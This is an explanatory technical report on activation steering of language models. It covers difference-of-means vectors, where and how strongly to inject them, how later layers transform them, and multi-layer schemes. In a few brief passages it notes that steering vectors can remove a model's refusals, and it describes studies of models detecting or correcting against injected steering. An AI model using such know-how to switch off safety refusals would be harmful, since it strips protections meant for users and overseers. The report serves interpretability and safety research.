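# Activation steering of language models: where to intervene, what access is needed, and what the results show about model internals

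## What activation steering is and what people conclude from it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) to the numbers the model is computing, and the computation continues from the altered values. A suitable vector can make the text friendlier, make it drift towards weddings, or stop the model from refusing requests it would otherwise refuse. Removing the vector restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups steering with fine-tuning and prompting, two more familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which are the numbers set by training, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the computation in between.

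Some researchers want steering only as a way to control models, while others treat its effects as evidence about how models work internally. They reason that if adding a vector makes a model more honest, the vector must be something like the model's own representation of honesty. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the experimenter changed, so it helps to start with how steering works.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

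Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In the GPT-2 models (OpenAI, 2019), d ranges from 768 in the smallest to 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2-XL. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for every token position, called the activation at that layer and position. A 12-layer model therefore produces 240 activations for a 20-token prompt.

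Each layer does two things, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out in equations. An attention step brings in information from other token positions. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither step replaces the activation. Both add to it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

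(The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling operation that real models also apply.) The activation at layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and write h for its value at a given layer and position. This additive design makes steering easy. A vector inserted at layer 10 joins the sum, and layer 11 receives it along with everything else.

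After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

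### Adding a vector, or taking one out

The steering equation is short:

steered h = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which has d numbers like h, and α is the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The experimenter also chooses the layer and the token positions at which to add αv.

The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. One collects prompts that show a trait and prompts that don't, records the activation for each at the chosen layer, averages the two groups and subtracts. Suppose that d is 3, that the trait is politeness, and that four prompts give these activations:

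| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| Polite 1 | (3, 1, 2) |
| Polite 2 | (5, 1, 0) |
| Curt 1 | (1, 1, 2) |
| Curt 2 | (1, 3, 0) |

The polite average is (4, 1, 1) and the curt average is (1, 2, 1), so v = (3, −1, 0). The third number varies between 2 and 0 within both groups, presumably because of something else in the prompts, and averaging cancels that variation. A single badly matched pair would not cancel it. For example, Polite 1 minus Curt 2 is (2, −2, 2), and the final 2 has nothing to do with politeness. Steering an activation h = (4, 2, 1) at strength 2 adds (6, −2, 0) and gives (10, 0, 1).

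Three geometric terms recur in this report. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which for v is √10 ≈ 3.16. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is zero, as with (3, −1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two norms. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for orthogonal ones to 1 for identical ones. The cosine similarity between v and the vector from the badly matched pair is about 0.73, so they point in related but different directions.

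Instead of adding v, an experimenter can remove whatever amount of it the activation already contains. This is directional ablation:

ablated h = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

For h = (4, 2, 1), h·v and ‖v‖² are both 10, so the formula subtracts v exactly once and leaves (1, 3, 1), which is orthogonal to v. Steering at α = −1 would give the same result here, but only because the two values happen to be equal. If both operations are then applied to (1, 3, 1), ablation changes nothing, while steering at α = −1 gives (−2, 4, 1). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas the shift from ablation depends on the activation's component along v.

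### Where the vectors come from

The idea of shifting a network's internal state in a particular direction predates its use on chatbots. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators, where shifting an internal vector could change a facial expression, and to a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a text model in 2017. They could fix the neuron's value to set the tone of the output.

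Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found their vectors by direct optimisation. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector v and used gradient descent (many small corrections, each in the direction that most improves a score) to find the v that made the sentence most probable under the smallest GPT-2, leaving the model itself unchanged. With the vector in place, the model reproduced the sentence nearly perfectly, scoring above 99 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the target text. They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive review sentences and those of 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of other sentences. This was already a difference of means, but computed from optimised vectors instead of recorded activations.

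In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered models without optimisation. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a single layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations at the start of a different prompt. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but after the addition it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The benchmark results are a better guide, because the published samples are the most compelling of three completions each. These results are more modest. On OPT, a model from Meta, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

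Later in 2023, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues computed activation differences for a set of prompt pairs and took their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They used these directions both to detect and to control concepts such as truthfulness, and directional ablation is among the operations they describe. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky and colleagues instead averaged the differences over hundreds of contrasting pairs, where Turner and colleagues had used one, to reduce the kind of noise that spoiled the badly matched pair above. They added the resulting vector at every token position after the prompt, but not within the prompt itself.

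Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a very large set. Any direction in the set can serve as v. Ostermann and colleagues cite an evaluation in which these vectors steered less well than differences of means. The weights of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations without changing them, can also serve as v.

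These recipes have less in common than it may seem. Optimisation searches for a vector v that produces a desired output. The difference of means measures how activations differ between two sets of prompts, and researchers check its effect on the output only afterwards. Experiments show that both methods can yield a vector that steers the model, but the two vectors are not guaranteed to be the same.

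### From the vector to the logits

Between the layer where v goes in and the logits lie all the remaining layers, and their combined effect is a complicated function of h. For a small push, calculus offers a simple substitute:

steered logits ≈ unsteered logits + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each of the d entries of the activation h. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which the logit of token i changes as entry j of h increases. Multiplying J by v gives, for each token, the sum of the rates in its row, weighted by the entries of v.

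The same v = (3, −1, 0) can be applied to a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "thanks" and "whatever". If their rows in J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), then Jv = (3, −1). At α = 0.5, the logit of "thanks" rises by 1.5 and that of "whatever" falls by 0.5. This change of 2 in their difference multiplies the odds in favour of "thanks" by e² ≈ 7.4. Adding a multiple of (1, 1, −1) would leave both logits unchanged, because J maps that vector to zero. The vectors that J maps to zero make up its null space.

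The approximation has two limits. First, J depends on the activation at which it is computed, so each prompt has its own J, and a vector that works well on one prompt may do little on another. Second, the approximation is only reliable for small changes to the activation. Turner and colleagues usually searched over coefficients from 3 to 20, multiplying a raw difference between activations, and there is no reason to assume in advance that the model's response is still approximately linear for changes of this size. The formula is useful for reasoning about what steering can and cannot distinguish, but one has to measure how accurately it predicts the logits at the strengths used in practice.

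### Who is in a position to steer

White-box access means being able to read and change a model's activations, while black-box access means only being able to send prompts and read the text it returns, sometimes with token probabilities. Most steering methods need white-box access twice, first to record the activations used to compute v and then to add v while the model runs. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work over an ordinary commercial interface, because providers generally don't store and expose intermediate activations. Anyone with the hardware can steer a model whose weights are public, but in practice only the company that runs a closed model can steer it.

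A few methods fall between prompting and activation steering. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) leaves the activations unchanged and adds a fixed bonus to the logits of tokens that are statistically typical of, for example, polite writing, choosing only among tokens the model already ranks highly. This requires no access to internal layers, but it does require changing the logits before the model picks a token, which a user who only sends prompts cannot do. The politeness of the output can therefore change without anyone having found a representation of politeness inside the model.

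### Three conclusions that people draw

The layer where a steering vector works best can seem to be where the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues observe that in work on steering vectors, "localisation" has usually come to mean finding the layer or token position at which steering is most effective. Subramani and colleagues could recover their sentences perfectly by adding a vector at layer 6 or 7 of GPT-2's 12, but scored only 34 on BLEU when they added it to the initial token vectors and under 7 when they added it just before the logits. They surmised that the middle layers hold especially rich representations. Turner and colleagues also describe the middle layers as the most effective, but when they tested a "weddings" vector on GPT-2-XL, the effect peaked at layer 6 of 48. Either the model represents weddings at an unusual layer, or the best layer for steering depends on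 more than where a concept is represented.

People also commonly conclude that a steering vector that works is the direction the model itself uses to represent the concept. Turner and colleagues take the success of their additions as experimental evidence that models represent features as directions, and they suppose that the direction for love versus hate stays roughly constant across a broad class of inputs. They limit the causal claim to the contexts they examined. Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three different sets of examples and used them to pick answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, the accuracies were 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%, against 32.3% for the standard way of scoring the models' answers. Zou and colleagues read the similar accuracies as a sign of one consistent internal concept of truthfulness.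 The results are evidence that the activations contain usable information about truth, but three different directions could also produce similar accuracies, and showing that a direction works does not by itself show that it is the one the model uses. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, arguing that finding a direction that switches refusal on and off does not imply that it uniquely or exhaustively captures how the model represents refusal.

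A final conclusion is that if a vector brings out a behaviour without any retraining, the model must already have been capable of it. Subramani and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the model already encodes the information needed to produce a target sentence. After analysing their vectors, they rejected the alternative explanation that the 768 numbers fitted to a single sentence contain the sentence themselves. Turner and colleagues use the term "elicitation overhang" for abilities that models have but nobody yet knows how to bring out.

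Yet their own example shows how a model could have an ability that users cannot reach by prompting. They imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain everything required for eloquent mathematics, but because no such text occurred in training, it will assign eloquent mathematics a low probability after any prompt, and there may be no prompt that elicits it. Steering might succeed by activating both abilities at once. A steering experiment sets the model's internal state by hand, so it gives direct evidence about what the model does in that state, but it does not show whether any prompt would produce that state.

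## Adding a vector at one layer: what the later layers do to it

Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the activation at layer 10 of a 32-layer model. Each of the remaining 22 layers then computes its attention and MLP outputs from an altered activation. After the last layer, the steered activation differs from the unsteered one by αv plus the changes that αv caused in those layers' outputs.

### How the change grows, turns or shrinks

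Call a layer's attention and MLP steps together a block, and write f(h) for what the block adds to its input h. The block turns h into h + f(h), and it turns the steered input into h + αv + f(h + αv). For a small push, f(h + αv) is close to f(h) + Bαv. B is the block's own Jacobian, which is like J except that it has a row for each entry of f(h) instead of each logit. Subtracting the unsteered result from the steered one leaves

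change after the block ≈ αv + Bαv = (I + B)αv

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries αv forward unchanged, and B represents the block's response to αv. Each later block multiplies the result by its own I + B.

A residual stream with only two numbers is enough to show what can happen. Here the experimenter adds (4, 0), and three blocks follow:

| Stage | Block's response to the change | Change afterwards |
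|---|---|---|
| Injection | | (4, 0) |
| Block 1 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Block 2 | (0, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Block 3 | (−3, 0) | (3, 3) |

Block 1 amplifies the change, block 2 passes it on and adds a component in a new direction, and block 3 cancels half of the component along the original direction. The final change is slightly longer than the original (4.24 against 4) and points 45 degrees away from it. The original (4, 0) is still in the sum, but block 3's output partly offsets it.

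For two blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives αv + B₁αv + B₂αv + B₂B₁αv. These terms are the vector itself, each block's response to it, and the second block's response to the first block's response. With 22 blocks there are about four million terms, so researchers measure their combined effect instead of tracing each one.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed block Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. One of their measures in effect takes a change in a random direction and compares the size of the block's response (B) with the size of the total change that comes out (I + B). In Llama this ratio falls from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. The idea that a vector travels along the residual stream more or less intact therefore fits the late layers much better than the early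 ones. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians came in complex pairs, which means that blocks rotate changes as well as stretching or shrinking them.

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and measured the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the combined effect. From the first layer of Llama to the last, it was 6.7 out of 4,096 possible directions, whereas for the last layer alone it was about 436. Training produces most of this narrowing. In OLMo, the end-to-end effective rank was about 326 before training and far lower afterwards (the paper gives 42 in one place and 55.5 in another). On these numbers, a vector added at an early layer comes out of the last layer mostly as a mixture of a few directions, whatever its original direction.

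Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on one token at a time, however, so their B leaves out everything that attention does between tokens. Like J, B is reliable only for small changes.

Experiments with real steering vectors show that later layers do change the direction of the shift. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracks the shift from an early injection through a model's later layers and compares it with the vectors trained for those layers. The shift soon became nearly orthogonal to them, although all the vectors served to improve reasoning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the content of an injection in a model that has to report whether anyone has injected a concept. A vector for "bread" was added at layer 37, with a second, learned vector also in place. One path ran from a feature for food and meals, through one for the boundaries between questions and answers,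 to a layer-60 feature that is active just before affirmative replies, so the bread vector was by then contributing to a "yes".

### How hard a push is

How much a given α changes the activation depends on the lengths of v and h. If h has norm 100 and v has norm 10, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation at α = 1 and half as long at α = 5. If v is also orthogonal to h, the addition turns the activation by about 6 degrees at α = 1 and about 27 degrees at α = 5.

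The angle matters because layer normalisation rescales a block's input to a roughly standard length before the block uses it. At α = 5 the steered activation has norm 112, so rescaling shrinks the original content by about 11%. At α = 50 the norm is 510 and the original content shrinks to a fifth of its usual size, so the later blocks receive mostly v and very little of the prompt.

Some researchers therefore define strength relative to the activations. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, the code scales each vector by the median activation norm at its layer, to give α the same meaning at every depth. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues instead chose the strength by its effect. Their vectors pull answers off topic, and for each one they searched for the strength at which a judge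 model scored first attempts at an answer an average of 30 out of 100.

Too large an α damages the text, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of why. In their simplified model every logit is a linear function of α. Suppose that the unsteered logits of "thanks", "please" and "whatever" are 0, 2 and 4, and that each unit of α adds 2, 1 and 0 to them:

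| α | "thanks" | "please" | "whatever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

As the steering strength α increases, steering towards politeness first raises the probability of the polite word "please" and then lowers it. A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than the average rate across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rate increases as the token with the fastest-rising logit gains probability. Here that token is "thanks", which has a probability of more than 99% at α = 8.

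Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token follows this rise and fall, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens that belong to it. The useful range of strengths lies between those peaks. This range differs between prompts, so no single α is right for all of them. The proof relies on strong assumptions, such as that each concept has its own separate set of words, but they report that experiments on eleven language models match the predictions.

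Steering can make a model's text less grammatical even at a well-chosen strength. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B with differences of means, using the best strength they found in a search. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 94% to 99%, but grammatical errors, averaged over their tasks, rose from 0.78 to 1.18 per hundred tokens. Their own method, which edits the features of a sparse autoencoder, raised errors to 0.95. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also cite Stickland and colleagues (2024), who found that large strengths could harm performance about as much as halving the computation used for training.

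### Which tokens receive the vector

A vector added at a generated token directly affects the prediction made at that token. A vector added at a prompt token affects later text only through attention and through the words the model has already written under its influence. The final prompt token is an exception because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position, so a vector added there affects the first word directly and the rest indirectly.

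Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, carry the steering vector's effect from one token position to another. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, isolates the part of a later head's output that is due to the steering vector. Apart from the effect of normalisation, this part is a fixed vector scaled by how much attention the head gives to steered tokens. The fixed vector depends on v and the head's weights and is the same for every prompt. If only one prompt token carries v and a head gives that token 20% of its attention, the head passes on 20% of the fixed vector. If every token carries v, the head passes on all of it, wherever it attends. This is one reason why steering every position is so much stronger than steering one, and why the same α can have a mild effect at one position but ruin the output when applied at all of them.

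Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether steering needs to continue throughout the answer. They first proved that, for a single attention head with everything else held fixed, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose a head gives the existing token a weight of 1 and reads the value 2 from it, and an added token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. The head's output stays the same if the existing token alone has the combined weight, 4, and the weighted average value, 5. This is possible when some direction changes the attention a token receives without changing the value read from it. The match is exact only for certain states of the attending token, and the possible error grows with distance from those states. They don't claim that the result extends to a whole model.

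They then steered for only a short span, starting at the final prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that continuous steering gives and did less damage to the models' general abilities. Sometimes a single token was enough. Brief steering also worked for the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning, long after the intervention had ended. By then the vector could affect the output only through stored activations and the text already written.

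Other methods keep steering but vary the strength from token to token. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a prompt acts like an intervention whose strength differs at each token, so the paper's method learns strengths that imitate a prompt's. The corrective methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measure how far each token's activation already lies along v and push only those that fall below a threshold.

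### Which layer works best

Researchers usually pick the layer by a sweep, steering at each layer in turn and comparing the results. The layers they settle on tend to lie near the middle, with wide variation:

| Source | Model | Aim of the steering | Layer | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | GPT-2 | Reproduce a given sentence | 6 or 7 of 12 | Best in a sweep |
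| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Talk about weddings | 6 of 48 | Best in a sweep |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Safety, fairness, truthfulness | 10 of 26 | Used in the main tests; middle layers did best |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Pull the answer off topic | 33 of 80 | Gave higher-quality results |

The usual explanation is a trade-off between intervening early and late. Later blocks can transform or counteract a vector added early, and the activations at that point may not yet contain the concept in a usable form. When the vector is added late, few blocks remain to build on the change or carry it to other tokens. This explanation is plausible, but a sweep over layers cannot separate these causes because they all vary with depth.

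*Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that takes both images and text by adding vectors at the image tokens, and earlier layers worked better than later ones. To find out why, it set the activations at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This badly damaged the model's output in the early layers but made almost no difference to coherence after layer 12. The later layers made little use of the activations at those tokens, so a vector added there could have little effect on the output. The best layer for steering in this experiment therefore depended on which token positions received the vector.

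*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) replaces the sweep over layers with a rule for steering the language of the output. The method computes a difference-of-means vector for every language at each layer and measures how much of the variation between these vectors lies along one shared direction. It then selects the layers where half of the variation does. The reasoning is that fluent text in a new language requires both what languages have in common and what distinguishes them. Steering other traits would need a different rule.

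### Choosing the layer for each input

A sweep normally ends with one layer for all prompts. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, argue that the best layer depends on the input, and they prove that it can with a tiny model that has no residual connection. Its first layer turns each word into two numbers, and the next sets any negative number to zero. The difference of means is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2, and a formula scores how well the output shows the desired behaviour:

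| Input | Activation at layer 1 | Score unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Word 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

For word 1, the second number is negative at layer 1 with or without steering, so the model discards it along with the −6 and keeps only the helpful +1. Steering at layer 2 lowers the score below its unsteered value because nothing discards the 4. For word 2, the second number is positive, so the model keeps it. Steering this word at layer 1 lowers the score below its unsteered value, and steering it at layer 2 raises the score.

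Gadgil and colleagues then tested real models on 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism or willingness to be corrected. They steered at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-probability of the answer that shows the trait minus that of the other answer. The slope of this difference against α is the "steerability". A slope of 1.26 means each unit increase in α multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 3.5.

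Trying every layer and picking the best one for each question made average steerability 55% higher than with the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% higher in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen, which has 40. These gains are upper limits, because picking the best of 32 or 40 results for each question raises the average even when the differences between layers follow no predictable pattern.

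The method itself has to predict the layer from the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues labelled each training question with its best layer and trained a small network to guess that label from an embedding, a vector that summarises the text. They tested it on questions the network had not seen, both with differences of means and with Learn to Steer, an existing method that computes a new vector for each input:

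| Model | Vector | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference of means | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Learn to Steer | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Difference of means | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Learn to Steer | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |

So the prompt does contain information about the best layer, though the predictor captures only a modest part of the possible gain. Steering also worked in the intended direction on a larger share of questions, up from 75% to 85% for Llama with differences of means. In a test with longer, free-form answers, steering Llama towards safety at the fixed layer had a slope of −0.045, indistinguishable from no effect, and using the predicted layers raised the slope to 0.857. One combination, Learn to Steer for truthfulness in Qwen, got slightly worse, within the margin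 of error. On the free-form datasets, the predictor picked the best layer only 40% to 45% of the time. Picking the second- or third-best layer is often good enough, because it may still beat the fixed one.

### When the model undoes the change

Block 3 in the two-number example cancelled part of the injected vector, and something similar happens in real models. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect. As McKenzie and colleagues summarise it, when a layer's contribution is removed, later layers compensate, with no sign of it in the text. This self-repair follows a removal, and later layers may not respond the same way to an added vector.

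*Steering Awareness* (2025) traces the effect of an added vector in a model that reports whether someone is steering it. At the injection layer, the vector made the model less likely to report steering. The signal for reporting steering recovered over the next six layers, and by layer 34 it was above its unsteered level. The experimenters then froze the attention outputs of chosen layers at their unsteered values. Freezing layers 29 and 30 weakened detection somewhat, but they had to freeze all of layers 29 to 41 to eliminate it. Several later layers together had reversed the vector's immediate effect.

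McKenzie and colleagues studied cases where a steered model corrects itself in its visible output, which they call endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while adding a vector for an unrelated subject at every generated token. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector for body positions was active. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly correct explanation with the vector still active. The judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

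Such restarts are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved its answer by restarting in 3.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features gave a similar rate of improvement, 3.6%. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if its answer drifted off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

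The gap between models may not be due to size alone. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers and three of the other models about 60% of the way through. They suggest that adding the vector earlier leaves more computation to correct it. Gemma-2-27B is evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation, since it rarely recovered even when the vector was added 48% of the way through.

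To look for a mechanism, they searched for autoencoder features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers shuffled across questions. They found 26, and setting all of them to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity didn't lower the recovery rate. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features reduced recovery by 30–45%. About half of the features were more active when the answer was on topic, and removing either half reduced recovery by a similar amount, so the 26 are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

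Most of the restarts don't require the model to detect the injected vector, because reading its own off-topic words is enough to make it start again. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the opening of an answer that steering had derailed and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. On the same source prompts, the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases and about half of those restarts succeeded, so the vector mainly hinders recovery.

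What happens after the restart is less clear. With the vector active, continuations scored 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 in the text that naturally followed its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains about half of the improvement. But the comparison favours the natural text, because they took only that text from answers selected for successful recovery. Some of the other half may come from this selection, and some from the wording of the correction, which could be better context than a generic passage. Any improvement left over would be resistance to the vector itself.

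## Steering at several layers at once

Multi-layer steering adds vectors for the same concept at two or more layers in the same run. If later layers weaken or redirect the first vector, another one added further along can compensate. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than one well-placed vector, partly because the total size of the added vectors usually grows with the number of layers steered.

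Steering several concepts at once is a different problem from steering one concept at several layers. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined up to four vectors for different writing styles, and one of their methods gave each style its own layer. With every method, adding vectors made the styles much weaker. Each style had only one vector, so the result doesn't show whether steering a single style works better at one layer or at four.

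### Ways to choose the vectors

The simplest method computes one vector v at one layer and adds αv at every chosen layer. This relies on the same direction working at every depth. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports near-orthogonal shifts, which cast doubt on that.

A common alternative is to compute a separate difference of means for each layer (v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on) from runs without steering. A single pass over the prompts gives the activations at every layer, so computing twelve vectors takes hardly more compute than computing one. The experimenter then adds αv₁ at layer 1, αv₂ at layer 2 and so on, usually with the same α throughout.

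*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), which studies traits such as flattery and making things up, normally adds one vector at one layer. When it steers at all layers, it adds v₁ at layer 1 and, at each later layer, the difference between that layer's vector and the previous layer's (v₂ − v₁ at layer 2, v₃ − v₂ at layer 3).

Another method re-estimates each vector with the earlier ones already in place:

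1. Compute the vector for the first layer from unsteered activations.
2. Rerun the prompts that lack the trait with this vector added, and record their activations at the second layer.
3. Subtract their average from the average for prompts with the trait. The remaining gap is the second vector.
4. Rerun the prompts with both vectors added to find the third, and continue up the layers.

In Activation Transport, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) work through the layers in this order, estimating a map at each layer rather than a fixed vector. In the linear version, the map rescales and shifts each entry of the activation so that that entry's distribution over one set of prompts matches its distribution over the other.

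An optimiser can also find all the vectors together. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steers a model that acts as a tutor. The model generates replies, and a second model labels the teaching move in each. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors at 12 layers to make replies with the intended move more probable than the others. All 12 vectors are active during training, so the optimiser works on their combined effect.

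Learned gates keep the directions fixed and vary the strength. In Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, the strength at each layer is

α = w·h + b

Each layer has its own learned vector w and number b, and h is the activation arriving at that layer, including the effects of any earlier steering. The direction is a difference of means scaled to length 1.

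### Counting the same shift several times

Separate vectors for each layer have a flaw. Because each block adds its output to the activation it receives, differences of means build up in the same way:

v₂ = v₁ + difference in what the block writes

The layer 2 steering vector, v₂, already contains the layer 1 vector, v₁. If the experimenter adds v₁ at layer 1, the residual connection carries it to layer 2, and adding v₂ there adds v₁ a second time.

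The clearest case is when the blocks between four layers pass the difference on unchanged and add nothing relevant to it (identity propagation). All four vectors then equal v. Adding v at layer 1 produces a shift of v, which reaches layer 2 intact. Adding v again at each later layer increases the shift to 2v, 3v and finally 4v, four times the difference that the prompts themselves produce. The increments are v, 0, 0 and 0, so using them instead adds v only once.

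Real blocks do write things, and the right correction depends on what they respond to. Suppose that a single number measures the trait, and compare three toy models. In the first, blocks only pass the number on. In the second, each block adds 1 on prompts with the trait, because of other information in those prompts, and ignores any injected vector. In the third, each block adds half of whatever amount reaches it, natural or injected. The table gives the shift at layer 4 at α = 1:

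| Method | Blocks pass it on | Blocks write it independently | Blocks amplify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural difference between the prompts | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Vector at layer 1 only | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Layer 1's vector reused at all four layers | 4 | 4 | 8.1 |
| Separate vector at each layer | 4 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Increments | 1 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Re-estimated vectors | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |

Increments reproduce the natural difference in the first two models but double it in the third. There the natural differences at the first two layers are 1 and 1.5, so the increment at layer 2 is 0.5. The block has already written 0.5 in response to the injected 1, so the increment adds the same amount again. The shift missing at layer 2 is v₂ − (I + B)v₁, but the increment is v₂ − v₁, which doesn't subtract the block's response, Bv₁. Blocks respond most strongly in the early layers, at least in the Llama model that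 Fernando and Guitchounts measured, so increments are probably least accurate there.

A smaller α can correct the final total. In the second toy model, separate vectors at α = 0.4 shift the four layers by 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 and 4, while the natural differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last shift matches, but the earlier ones are too small. An experimenter who tunes α may therefore never notice the double-counting. Double-counting matters most when someone compares steering at one layer with steering at several at the same α, because the total shift is then larger with several layers.

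### When steering changes the activations that the vectors came from

Steering vectors can have the right total length and still point the wrong way. Suppose activations have two entries and, without steering, the trait makes a difference of (4, 0) at both layer 1 and layer 2. The experimenter adds (4, 0) at layer 1. The block between the layers responds to this unusual input by adding (0, −3), so the shift that reaches layer 2 is (4, −3). The increment for layer 2 is (4, 0) − (4, 0) = (0, 0), which leaves the error in place. Adding a separately computed vector, (4, 0), gives (8, −3). Re-estimating the layer 2 vector while steering at layer 1 would give the missing (0, 3), because the estimate uses the activations that steering actually produces.

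The re-estimated vector corrects only the average shift, so a particular prompt may need a different correction. It also depends on the strength of the earlier vectors, so doubling every α after the estimate once again produces activations that nobody has measured.

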